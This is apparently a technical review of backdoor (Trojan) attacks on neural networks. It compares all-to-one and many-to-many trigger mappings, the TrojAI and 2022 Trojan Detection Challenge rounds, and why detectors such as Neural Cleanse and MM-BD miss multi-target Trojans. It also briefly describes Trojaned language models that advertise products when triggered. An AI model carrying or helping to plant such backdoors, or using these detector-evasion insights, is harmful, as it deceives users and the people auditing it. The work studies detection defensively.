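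Unlike the first rounds, the later ones test detectors on networks with several target classes. A detector that expects at most one target class per network may have trouble with a network that has four. But it can still find each of the four triggers separately, whereas in an all-to-all Trojan a single pattern connects every class to its target. A detector that looks for pairs sharing a trigger would find few in Round 11.

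The evaluation server in that round also allowed only 15 minutes per network. A classifier with 130 classes has 16,770 ordered class pairs. At the 12 seconds per pair that Xiang and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10's small images, searching them all would take about 56 hours. The time limit alone forced teams to use methods that examine only some of the pairs or none.

### When there are no classes to map

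In an object detection round, the network draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. A trigger can change a box's label, which still involves a source class and a target class. But Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that delete a box, move it or add one where there is nothing. Deleting a box involves a source class but no target class, while adding one involves only a target class. The triggers instead vary in their effect and in whether they affect a single object or every object of a class. In one picture from Reese and colleagues, the network misses a zebra with a patch on it but still finds the other zebras.

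The text rounds began with sentiment classification, where a network judges whether a text, such as a review, is positive or negative. The triggers were words or short phrases inserted into the text. With only two labels, there are three possible mappings: positive to negative, negative to positive, or both at once. Swapping both labels is the smallest possible all-to-all mapping, so even a round full of such swaps would provide little evidence about networks with ten or forty classes. Later text rounds relied less on fixed classes. In extractive question answering, the network selects a passage from a text as its answer, so the attacker's target has to be a piece of text or a position in it.

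For large language models, the testers first trained models on fixed pairs of trigger and response. These proved easy to detect. Given only the word "mercury", a Trojaned model would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", because those words had appeared together so often in the training that inserted the Trojan. The testers then replaced the fixed response with a type of behaviour. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product. It also generated advertisements that were not in its training data.

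In a loose sense, this is closer to a many-to-many Trojan than anything in the image rounds, since one trigger produces different outputs for different inputs. But there is no list of sources and targets to recover, so a detector built for class pairs cannot be used. The same applies to the networks that control agents. In one of these rounds, an agent had to cross a grid with a strip of lava, and a Trojaned agent learned to walk into the lava when the trigger was present.

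### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

A separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, used standard image collections instead of artificial traffic signs: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and German traffic signs. Its main track provided 1,000 networks each for training, validation and testing. Half of the networks had Trojans. Half of those used a patch as the trigger, and the rest used a pattern blended into the whole picture. According to the published rules, *Tracks*, every attack was all-to-one with a randomly chosen target.

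This choice also mattered for another part of the competition, in which teams received Trojaned networks and had to name the target label. That task makes sense only if each network has exactly one. For an all-to-all Trojan on CIFAR-10, teams would have had to list ten pairs of source and target labels.

The *Trojan Detection Challenge* organisers made detection harder in a different way from NIST. They inserted Trojans by retraining clean networks, rather than training from scratch, and penalised the networks for becoming too different from clean ones. They also trained each network to react only to its exact trigger. Competitors in a further track tried to hide Trojans even better while keeping an average attack success rate of at least 97%. The final round tested detectors on 1,000 digit classifiers that used one of the winning hiding methods. According to a post on the challenge's forum,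 the attack specifications came from the same distribution as before, so these networks also had all-to-one Trojans.

TrojAI includes one-to-one and two-to-one Trojans and networks with several triggers, while the 2022 challenge has only all-to-one Trojans.

### Reading a high score

NIST warns that a leaderboard score describes a detector's performance on one dataset and does not measure its general quality. A detector could score almost perfectly on a dataset that contains no many-to-many Trojans. For example, if a dataset has 100 clean networks and 100 Trojaned ones, all with a single target class, a detector that assigns a Trojan probability of 0.99 to every Trojaned network and 0.01 to every clean one has a ROC-AUC of 1 and a cross-entropy of 0.01, both close to the best possible.

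Suppose 50 of the Trojaned networks are replaced with all-to-all ones, which the detector misses and also gives 0.01. The ROC-AUC falls to 0.75 and the cross-entropy rises to 1.16, which is worse than always answering 0.5. On the original 200 networks, this detector would score the same as one that could find all 50.

The image rounds also gave teams no reason to prefer the second kind of detector. Searching for more kinds of mapping takes more time, which the server limited, and each extra search could find a natural Trojan and raise a false alarm. Teams had a better chance of winning if they concentrated on the mappings in the training set. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the networks grew larger in the later phases. That judgement covers rounds of every kind, but none of the described image designs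 had a many-to-many trigger, so it doesn't show how well trigger inversion detects such Trojans in image classifiers.

The winning detectors might still work on many-to-many Trojans. Some of them analyze a network's weights without searching for a target class, and these might do equally well. To find out, somebody has to train networks with such Trojans and run the detectors on them.

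## Why do the mappings leave different traces in the trained network?

A detector built for single-target Trojans will find many-to-many ones only if they also leave the trace it looks for. There is reason to expect their traces to differ. A network can send every triggered picture to one class just by detecting the trigger, but to give each class its own target, it must also recognise what the rest of the picture shows.

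Arithmetic on class scores makes this more precise. The derivation below has no published source and applies to a much simpler network than the ones attackers train.

### One push for every picture

Take a classifier with the classes 0, 1 and 2. Without a trigger, every picture gets a raw score of 5 for its true class and 0 for the other two. Now suppose the trigger adds the same three numbers, c = (c₀, c₁, c₂), to the scores of every picture, whatever it shows. With c = (6, 0, 0), the result is an all-to-one Trojan:

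| True class | Scores without trigger | Scores with trigger | Label with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0, 0) | (11, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 5, 0) | (6, 5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 5) | 0 |

Other values of c give the other single-target mappings. With c = (6, 0, 2), a triggered 1 is still classified as 0, but a triggered 2 scores (6, 0, 7) and is still classified as 2, so the mapping is one-to-one. The same method works for any number of classes if c adds 6 to the target class's score, 0 to each source class's score, and 2 to the score of every class that the trigger should not affect.

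No choice of c can produce the cyclic mapping in which 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. For each triggered picture, the target's score has to overtake the 5 of the true class:

- c₁ > c₀ + 5
- c₂ > c₁ + 5
- c₀ > c₂ + 5

The left sides add up to c₀ + c₁ + c₂, and the right sides add up to the same sum plus 15. The sum would have to be larger than itself, so the three conditions can't all hold.

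The same argument holds for any scores. Let g be the lead that a picture's true class has over its target class when there is no trigger. The trigger must raise the target's score by more than g relative to the true class's score. If the network classifies the clean pictures correctly, the leads around a cycle add up to more than zero, so the relative rises must too. But the relative rises add up to exactly zero, because the amount the trigger adds to each class's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a trigger that adds the same amounts to every picture's scores can't produce the whole cycle.

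Every all-to-all mapping contains a cycle, since anyone who keeps moving from a class to its target must eventually return to a class they have already visited. Of the roughly ten billion X-to-X mappings on ten classes, about 76% contain at least one cycle. (The others correspond to what mathematicians call rooted forests, and there are 11⁹ of those, or about 2.4 billion, including the one in which nothing changes.)

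Some mappings have several targets but no cycle, such as 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 in a network with four classes. With scores of 5 and 0, the shared push fails here too, because the first pair requires c₁ > c₃ and the second requires c₃ > c₁. But it can be enough if the classes already resemble their targets. For example, if clean 0s also score 2 for class 1, and clean 2s also score 2 for class 3, then c = (0, 6, 0, 6) produces both changes.

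### Combining the trigger with the class

A network can implement a cycle with units that respond only when the trigger and the features of a particular class are both present. Let T be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let F₀ be 1 if the picture has the features of class 0 and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, T + F₀ − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If this output adds 6 to the score of class 1, a triggered picture of class 0 scores (5, 6, 0) and is classified as class 1, while the scores of triggered pictures from other classes don't change. Two more units of this kind complete the cycle, whereas the all-to-one Trojan needs only T.

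*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that an all-to-all attack on K classes breaks down into K attacks with the same trigger, each with its own source and target. This doesn't fully describe what the network has learned, because a single shift shared by all source classes can produce any one of the K pairs but not all of them together.

The derivation is exact only for a linear classifier with a trigger that adds a fixed pattern P to the pixels. Such a classifier computes its scores as Wx + b, so the trigger always adds WP to the scores. The change a sticker makes also depends on the pixels it covers. In a deep network, the non-linear layers can make the trigger's effect depend on the rest of the picture, which is how the digit networks of Gu and colleagues could follow a cyclic rule with more than 99% success.

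The derivation gives only the minimum that each mapping requires. Training may find a more complicated solution even when a simple one exists, so experiments have to show whether trained networks stay near that minimum, and in particular whether all-to-one networks use a shared push.

One-to-one attacks can cause collateral damage, in which the trigger also affects classes other than the source. This hints that networks often learn a shared push towards the target, since such a push would affect other classes unless training suppressed it. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) found collateral damage in many of its classifiers, but attributes it to the affected classes having patterns like those of the source class. A shared push should instead most affect the classes whose clean scores already lean towards the target. Both explanations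 could be true, but they predict that different classes will be affected whenever the source and target don't look alike.

### Success rates under the two mappings

If an all-to-all Trojan works only when the network recognises the true class, it should fail on most of the pictures that the network would misclassify anyway. Its attack success rate should therefore be close to or below the clean accuracy, a limit that doesn't apply to an all-to-one Trojan.

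*WaNet* (2021) introduced the warping trigger and tested both mappings on four image collections. Niu and colleagues trained networks with five kinds of trigger under both mappings on CIFAR-10. The table omits their WaNet result, which nearly matches the one in the original paper. All values are percentages, and the last column gives the clean accuracy of the all-to-all network.

| Trigger and pictures | All-to-one success | All-to-all success | Clean accuracy | Source |
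|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, digits | 99.86 | 95.90 | 99.44 | *WaNet* |
| Warping, CIFAR-10 | 99.55 | 93.36 | 94.43 | *WaNet* |
| Warping, German traffic signs | 98.78 | 98.31 | 99.39 | *WaNet* |
| Warping, faces | 99.33 | 78.58 | 78.73 | *WaNet* |
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 94.41 | 94.63 | Niu and colleagues |
| Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 87.94 | 94.89 | Niu and colleagues |
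| Wave-shaped stripes, CIFAR-10 | 98.96 | 84.34 | 94.66 | Niu and colleagues |
| Pattern computed for each picture, CIFAR-10 | 99.24 | 92.72 | 94.40 | Niu and colleagues |

The clearest case is the face dataset, whose eight classes combine three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile). The network classifies only about 79% of clean pictures correctly, and the all-to-all Trojan succeeds at nearly the same rate. The all-to-one Trojan succeeds more than 99% of the time, including on many faces that the network can't classify correctly.

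In five of the eight rows, the all-to-all rate is within two percentage points of the clean accuracy. It is about seven points lower for the blended picture and ten points lower for the stripes. Both triggers lie over the whole picture and may make the object harder to recognise. The 3.5-point gap for the digits has no equally obvious explanation.

Read this way, an all-to-all success rate above 90% does not necessarily mean the attack is weak. In *Impart*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) quote success rates for the warping trigger on CIFAR-10 of 99.56% for all-to-one and 94% for all-to-all, and find the all-to-all rate unsatisfactory. They also report about 94% for two other attacks, even though those attackers have full knowledge of the network. But their clean comparison network classifies only 94.81% of CIFAR-10 correctly. If that accuracy is roughly the limit for all-to-all success,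 all three attacks have nearly reached it.

An all-to-all Trojan may also be harder to learn. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with triggers in 0.2% of the training pictures, or 100 pictures. The rate was 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. As with the cyclic triggers of Li and colleagues, part of this drop could come from having fewer examples to learn from, since an all-to-all attack has only about ten poisoned pictures for each pair of source and target classes.

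The same paper, from November 2025, reports that multi-target attacks are much more robust to existing defences than single-target attacks. The six defences it tested reduced the success rate of a single-target attack from 97.4% to less than 12.1%. None was reliable against attacks with two to ten targets, and the attacks' success rate stayed above 70% in half the settings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the defences relying on assumptions that hold only for a single target. For example, one defence assumes that a network learns the Trojan faster than its ordinary task, which is plausible if the network only has to notice a trigger but less so if it also has to recognise ten classes. The experiments measured whether an attack still worked after the defence, so they don't directly show how hard it is to tell a Trojaned network from a clean one.

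### Larger triggers

Edraki and colleagues also found that larger triggers raised the success rate of many-to-one Trojans but lowered it for many-to-many and mixed ones. A many-to-one Trojan only requires the network to detect the trigger, and a larger trigger is easier to detect. But a larger trigger also covers more of the object, which the network must recognize in a many-to-many Trojan because the target label depends on it.

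Edraki and colleagues give much the same explanation. They placed their trigger patches at random positions, so a patch often covered part of the object, and they argue that the network must learn joint features of the trigger and the object. As the patch grows, these features depend more on the trigger, which is the same for every class.

The Imagenette attacks of Xiang and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since the largest mappings mostly failed with a small patch but worked with a faint pattern. The patch may have been too small for the network to learn reliably in combination with each class, while a faint pattern hides very little of the object. Success probably depends on how well the network can detect the trigger and how much of the object remains visible, and the trigger's size affects both. A direct test would measure how often a clean network still recognises the triggered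 pictures and compare that rate with the success rate of the many-to-many attack.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

Success rates measure how a network behaves on triggered pictures, which a buyer doesn't have, so Edraki and colleagues looked for traces that show up on clean pictures. Their Odysseus collection has 3,460 networks, about half of them clean, with over 1,000 for each of three sets of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

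The Trojaned networks cover many-to-one, many-to-many and mixed mappings. The many-to-many mappings are all-to-all, so they contain cycles and a shared push can't produce them. The team used colour filters and 47 trigger patterns, and most patches covered 1 to 3% of the picture. They trained four well-known architectures on each of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, and four smaller designs on MNIST. They rejected a Trojaned network if its clean accuracy differed too much from that of clean networks, for example by two percentage points.

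The quantity they compared is the margin. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network switches from one label to another, and the margin is the average distance from a clean picture to the nearest such boundary:

margin = average over clean pictures x of ‖T_x‖

Here T_x is the smallest change that takes x to a boundary, and the bars stand for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from x to the boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 4) has a score, w·x + b, of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away.

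A deep network has no such formula. Edraki and colleagues used an approximation by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, which treats the network as linear near the picture and corrects itself as it goes:

1. For every other class, compute how far its score lies behind that of the current label, and how quickly the gap closes as the pixels change.
2. Divide the gap by the length of that rate of change. This gives an estimated distance to the boundary with each class.
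3. Move the picture to the closest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat the calculation from the new position. Otherwise, add up all the moves to get T_x.

The method is a heuristic, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. It can overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary but not underestimate it, because any change that alters the label must cross a boundary.

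The table gives the average margins, with the difference from clean networks in brackets. Distances cannot be compared across rows because they depend on image size and the scale of the pixel values.

| Networks | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 (−40.0%) | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.8460 (−20.2%) | 0.8957 (−15.5%) | 0.8828 (−16.7%) |
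| CIFAR-10 | 0.9183 | 0.8936 (−2.7%) | 0.9743 (+6.1%) | 0.9733 (+6.0%) |
| FashionMNIST | 0.2692 | 0.2433 (−9.6%) | 0.2845 (+5.7%) | 0.27 (+0.3%) |

Many-to-one networks have smaller margins than clean ones in all four rows, and many-to-many networks have larger margins than many-to-one networks in all three rows that include both. Compared with clean networks, many-to-many networks have larger margins on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST but clearly smaller ones on MNIST. A rule that treats a small margin as a sign of a Trojan would therefore miss the average many-to-many network on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

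The differences are often small, which isn't surprising. A working trigger moves a picture across a boundary, so the nearest boundary can't be further away than the length of the trigger's change. But this limit is loose. On CIFAR-10, a 4-by-4-pixel patch has 48 colour values. If each changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change has a length of about 3.5, nearly four times the average margin of a clean network. An attacker can therefore add a working trigger of this size without moving the nearest boundary of any clean picture.

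The table has averages but no measure of spread, which makes the 2.7% difference on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret. Each average includes four architectures, so a different mix of architectures in the clean and Trojaned groups could produce a difference of that size. For example, if half of one group's networks had a margin of 0.8 and the other half 1.0, the average would be 0.90. If 62% of the other group's networks had the larger margin, their average would be 0.924, or 2.7% higher, even if Trojans had no effect. And even if both groups had the same mix, the margins of individual clean and Trojaned networks could overlap almost completely.

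Misclassified pictures may also cause small differences. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, explains that a picture the network already gets wrong needs no change. If such pictures count as zero distance, raising the error rate by two percentage points would lower the average margin by roughly 2%.

Noise in the training pictures could also affect the traces. Edraki and colleagues added background noise to prevent accidental activation of the Trojans, and describe it as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting overly complicated patterns. If the clean networks were trained without this noise, it could have widened the margins of all the Trojaned groups. That would affect every comparison with clean networks, but not the comparison between many-to-one and many-to-many networks.

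The largest difference, 40%, comes from TrojAI's dry run, which NIST advises researchers not to use. The drop of about 20% on MNIST is stronger evidence for a smaller margin in many-to-one networks, although it comes from simple images and small networks.

### A shared direction

The change T_x that DeepFool finds for a picture is approximately perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary where the two meet. If the boundary is nearly flat, the normal vectors for different pictures point along the same line. Edraki and colleagues calculated these vectors for 600 pictures per class on CIFAR-10 and 300 per class on FashionMNIST, scaled each to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix.

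The singular values of the matrix measure how much of this collection of vectors lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes, from largest to smallest. Since every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to the number of pictures. An axis's energy is its share of this total. For example, if three of four two-pixel pictures have horizontal normals and the fourth has a vertical one, the squares are 3 and 1, so the first axis has 75% of the energy. Reversing one of the horizontal normals doesn't change these values, so a high share shows that the normals lie mostly along a common axis, but they may point in opposite directions along it.

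The method comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which applied it to an ordinary network without a Trojan. The singular values fell quickly even there, so most normals lay in a small part of the space of possible changes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar result for adversarial changes to handwritten digits, with a slower fall after adversarial training. A quick fall therefore doesn't by itself indicate a Trojan. A detector has to compare the speed of the fall with that in clean networks trained in a similar way.

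Clean networks also have a weak natural tendency to let a single change push many classes toward the same label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested one fixed change on many photographs and found that a few "dominant labels" attracted large numbers of the misclassified pictures. This looks more like a many-to-one mapping than a cycle, although the networks also tended to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, with each other.

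In Odysseus, Edraki and colleagues plotted the first 100 singular values for clean, many-to-one and many-to-many networks, divided by the largest. Both Trojan curves fell below the clean networks' curve after the first few values. The researchers concluded that inserting a Trojan creates a "dominant direction" under either mapping, and built a detector around it. The first 100 values held 2% less energy in many-to-one networks than in clean ones, and 3% more in many-to-many networks.

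These findings can all be true, but they don't support the conclusion equally well for both mappings. The energy in the first 100 values equals the first value's share multiplied by the sum of the squared heights of the curve. Suppose that in a clean network the first value's share is 10% and the sum is 6, which gives 60%. For a many-to-many network, the energy rises to 63% while the curve falls, reducing the sum to, say, 5. The first value's share must then have risen, in this example to 12.6%, so the first axis has become more important.

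In a many-to-one network, both the total and the sum fall. With a total of 58%, the first share is 11.6% if the sum is 5, which is more than in the clean network, but only 9.8% if the sum is 5.9. The curve can be lower because the first value grew or because the others shrank, and the energy figure isn't enough to tell which. The published figures are therefore stronger evidence for a dominant axis in many-to-many networks than in many-to-one networks, even though the derivation gives more reason to expect one in many-to-one networks.

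A common axis in a many-to-many network is consistent with the derivation, because the singular values describe changes to the pixels, while the derivation concerns changes to the class scores. All source classes share the same trigger, even when their targets differ, so one pixel change could bring ten classes to ten different boundaries.

Niu and colleagues found evidence of this kind by computing adversarial examples for Trojaned networks without specifying a target. An all-to-one network on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's target label to more than 40% of 10,000 adversarial examples, whereas those for a clean network were spread almost evenly over the wrong classes. All-to-all networks most often gave the adversarial examples from each class the target label that the attacker had chosen for that class.

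In the last convolutional layer, the activity produced by a Trojaned network's adversarial examples was closer to that produced by triggered pictures than to that produced by adversarial examples made for a clean network. With a small patch as the trigger, the average distances were 0.97 and 2.09, respectively. The other four triggers gave similar results. Searching for the easiest way to fool the network often seems to activate part of the Trojan.

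To explain this, Niu and colleagues proved a theorem for a linear classifier whose trigger adds a fixed pattern. Under certain assumptions, a minimum share of the adversarial change must lie along the trigger's direction. They describe the change and the trigger as very similar, but their formula guarantees less than that. The guaranteed share never exceeds about 0.38, however strong the trigger is or however many pictures are poisoned, so even the strongest guarantee allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the two. That share is still far above chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically have a share of about 0.02. But the theorem can't explain the all-to-all networks, because a linear classifier with this kind of trigger can't map the labels in a cycle.

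Odysseus places its triggers at random positions, which adds a complication. A 4-by-4-pixel patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 841 places, and each placement changes a different set of pixels. If DeepFool were recovering parts of the patch, we would expect it to find many directions instead of one. The common axis may therefore reflect a broader effect of the poisoned training data rather than the trigger itself.

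### Opposite changes in curvature

Edraki and colleagues interpret the energy figures as a measure of how strongly the boundary curves around clean pictures. Less energy in the first 100 values means the normals point in more varied directions, as they would on a more curved surface. By this measure, many-to-one Trojans make the boundary slightly more curved and many-to-many Trojans slightly less curved.

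The normals would vary somewhat even if every boundary were flat, because each pair of classes has its own boundary. But in a linear classifier with ten classes, all the normals fit into nine dimensions, so nine singular values would contain all the energy. Energy outside the first 100 therefore shows that the boundaries aren't flat. This energy measures curvature only indirectly, though, and the differences of 2% and 3% come without a measure of spread, so they raise the same doubts as the margins.

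A fairly natural explanation for the traces of many-to-one Trojans is that the target class's region has to extend close to all the other classes without including their clean images. This bends the decision boundary and brings it closer to those images, which fits both the lower energy and the smaller margins.

The many-to-many result is harder to explain. A Trojan that must combine the trigger with the class should need a more complicated network, yet the boundary around clean pictures seems to become simpler. The extra complexity may lie near triggered pictures, which this analysis didn't cover. That would explain why it doesn't appear around clean pictures, but not why the boundaries there become straighter than in a clean network.

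Edraki and colleagues suggest that the poisoned images act as a regulariser because each true class has only one target and the poisoning ratio is small. They present this as an untested belief. Both conditions also hold for many-to-one Trojans, which show the opposite effect, so they can't be the whole explanation. Many-to-many networks also have a smaller margin on MNIST, which is hard to explain if the poisoned images act as a regulariser that straightens boundaries and widens margins.

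One could test this idea by training networks with the same number of triggered pictures but correct labels. If the margin grew by the same amount, the added pictures would be responsible rather than the mapping. One could also raise the poisoning ratio in steps for each mapping and measure the margin and the energy each time, using several networks of each architecture to show the natural variation between clean networks.

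## Why do detectors that look for one unusual target class miss many-to-many Trojans?

Many detectors for trained networks calculate one number for each class and flag the network if one class's number is far from the rest. This suits an all-to-one Trojan, because only the target class has a trigger that makes the network assign it images from every other class. A many-to-many Trojan can undermine the comparison because it may not send all triggered images to a single class, and if every class is a target, there are no unaffected classes to compare with.

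### How Neural Cleanse looks for a target class

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019 that later papers often use as a benchmark, tries to reconstruct a patch trigger for each class. It assumes that the attacker's patch is small, and that sending most pictures to any other class takes a large patch. Xiang and colleagues describe the search, which uses the mask m and the pattern u from the definition of a sticker trigger. For a possible target class t, it minimises

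J_t(m, u) = average over clean pictures x of [−ln p_t((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u)] + λ‖m‖₁

Here p_t is the probability that the network gives to class t, so the first term is small when the network assigns the patched pictures to that class. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ measures the patch's size by summing the mask's values, and λ sets how much that size counts. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which lets the optimisation shrink the patch gradually.

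The whole method has four steps:

1. Start with a mask and a pattern that cover the entire picture, with values around 0.5. For a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the starting size is about 512.
2. Adjust both to reduce J_t. Raise λ while enough pictures (for example, 90%) reach class t, and lower it when too few do.
3. Record the final size s_t, then repeat the search for every other class.
4. Check whether one size is unusually small.

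The last step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects:

MAD = median of |s_i − median(s)| over all classes i

score_t = (median(s) − s_t) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse reports a Trojan if the score of any class exceeds 2.

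Suppose the ten classes of a network need patches of sizes 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The sorted distances from the median are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 79, so the MAD is 4. The class with the smallest patch scores 79 / (1.4826 × 4) = 13.3, and the detector flags it as the target. The next smallest patch, 90, scores only 1.5.

Xiang and colleagues object that a threshold of 2 suits a test of one class but is too low for a test of ten. Under a normal distribution, a single unaffected class would exceed the threshold about 2.3% of the time, but at least one of ten independent classes would exceed it about 21% of the time. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged four of ten clean networks, a higher rate than 21%.

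### What changes with several target classes

Now suppose the network has a cyclic all-to-all Trojan. The attacker's patch sends 0s to class 1, 1s to class 2 and so on. When Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that sends everything to class 1, the attacker's patch works on only one of the nine other classes, the 0s. The search has to find a patch that works on all nine, and that patch may need to be about as large as in a clean network. If the smallest size in the example were 93 instead of 20, the median and the MAD would still be 99 and 4, and no class would score above 1.5.

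The defender could search separately for each source class, and Neural Cleanse suggests a variant of this search for Trojans with few sources. The search would then find a small patch for every target, with sizes of, for example, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23 and 23. The median would be 20.5 and the MAD 1.5, so the smallest patches would score only 2.5 / (1.4826 × 1.5) = 1.1. The detector would find ten working triggers but still report a clean network, because none of them is unusually small compared with the others.

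Comparing all 90 class pairs would make the affected pairs stand out again, since an all-to-all Trojan affects only ten of them, but the detector would also flag natural Trojans.

The method can tolerate several unusual classes as long as they are fewer than half, but it fails abruptly when they reach half. Suppose a ten-class network has several all-to-one triggers, each with its own target, so that each target class has a small patch that works on all pictures. With four targets, the patch sizes might be 19, 20, 21, 22, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is still 99, and the smallest patch scores 6.3. With five targets, the sizes might be 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median then falls to 61, the MAD rises to 41.5, and the smallest patch scores only 0.7.

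A 2-to-2 Trojan on ten classes leaves at least eight non-target classes, so a shortage of unaffected classes can't explain a failure to detect it. The search itself must be failing, because it looks for one patch that works on all source classes.

A result in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this explanation. On CIFAR-10 networks with small-patch triggers, Neural Cleanse detected the Trojan and identified the correct target in 93.3% of one-to-one attacks, almost as often as in all-to-one attacks (96.7%), even though eight of the nine non-target classes in the one-to-one attacks were not sources. The reason could be collateral damage: if the trigger also sends those eight classes to the target, the search for a single patch still succeeds. In a many-to-many attack, training assigns different targets to the other source classes, so the trigger can't send them all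 to one class.

Some detectors that don't use trigger inversion also assume a single unusual class. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector that adds up the weights leading to each class in the network's last layer. In an all-to-one Trojan, a much wider range of images must be assigned to the target class than to the others, which tends to give the target an unusually large sum. The detector looks for this with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all values. If an all-to-all Trojan raised all ten sums by similar amounts, there would be no such gap. Setting the alarm threshold using many example networks would not help, because the statistic would still measure how far one class's sum is from the others.

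### The maximum margin of MM-BD

MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection) doesn't try to reconstruct a trigger. For each class c, it looks for the input that makes the network favour that class most strongly:

r_c = maximum over all inputs x of [g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among the other classes k]

Here g_c(x) is the score of class c before softmax. This maximum margin is a difference between class scores, whereas the margin of Edraki and colleagues is the distance between an image and a decision boundary. MM-BD needs no clean images. It starts from 30 images of random noise, changes each one step by step to increase the margin of class c, and keeps the largest margin it finds.

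Wang and colleagues expect a target class to have an unusually large maximum margin, because the network sees the same trigger again and again in training while ordinary features of a class vary from picture to picture. They support this with a short calculation for a linear classifier, whose score for class c is w_c·x. Suppose training makes the label of every training picture lead by at least τ. Take a clean picture x of source class s, and the same picture with an added trigger v and the label t. Then

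(w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ

and adding the two gives

(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone must put the target class's score above the source class's by at least twice the lead that training guarantees for a clean picture. This sets a minimum for the target class but no maximum for the others, so the larger margin is plausible but not proven.

The calculation fails for a cyclic mapping with one trigger because, as with the shared push, the last inequality can't hold for every pair in the cycle. A deep network can still learn the mapping, but the linear argument gives no reason to expect large maximum margins when it does.

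To decide whether the largest value, r_max, is unusual, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) to the values of the other K − 1 classes. If H(r_max) is the share of this distribution below r_max, the p-value is

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a value larger than 99.9% of the fitted distribution gives p = 0.009 and an alarm. A value larger than 99% gives p = 0.086 and no alarm, because the largest of several ordinary values will often be fairly large.

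On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 77 to 90% of Trojans with one source class and 90 to 100% of those with every class except the target as a source, depending on the trigger. It wrongly flagged 13% of clean networks. The method works even when there are few source classes because it doesn't use images from them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in an all-to-all attack, the Trojan affects every class's maximum margin. The detector then fits its distribution to nine affected classes instead of nine unaffected ones. They call unsupervised detection of such attacks "clearly an ill-posed problem" and, instead of comparing classes within the same network, use a threshold calibrated on other networks.

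### What the AUC of 0.2470 measures

To test the remedy, Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks in which every class was the target of one randomly chosen source class. They compared the maximum margins of these target classes with those of the classes in ten clean networks and reported an AUC of 0.2470.

Wang and colleagues' score of 0.2470 is the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 0.25. The highest possible score was therefore 0.25, and guessing would have given about 0.03, whereas an ordinary ROC-AUC of 0.2470 would be far worse than guessing. The average detection rate over this range was 0.2470 / 0.25, or 98.8%. Since the detection rate cannot fall as the threshold becomes less strict, the area under the full curve must be at least 0.988.

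The result is excellent, but it doesn't show whether the method works on a many-to-many Trojan with one trigger. Wang and colleagues generated a separate patch for each pair of classes, so each network contained ten one-to-one Trojans. A network can learn to associate each patch with a fixed target class, without combining a single trigger with the features of the input's original class. Wang and colleagues call the attack more general than the original cyclic one, which is true of its target assignments but not its trigger.

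The curve also describes individual classes rather than whole networks. A buyer would have to decide how many suspicious classes justify an alarm, and even a low false positive rate per class adds up when a network has ten classes. The buyer would also need clean networks for the same task to set the threshold, but the main version of MM-BD assumes that none are available, and a buyer who had one could use it instead of the suspect network.

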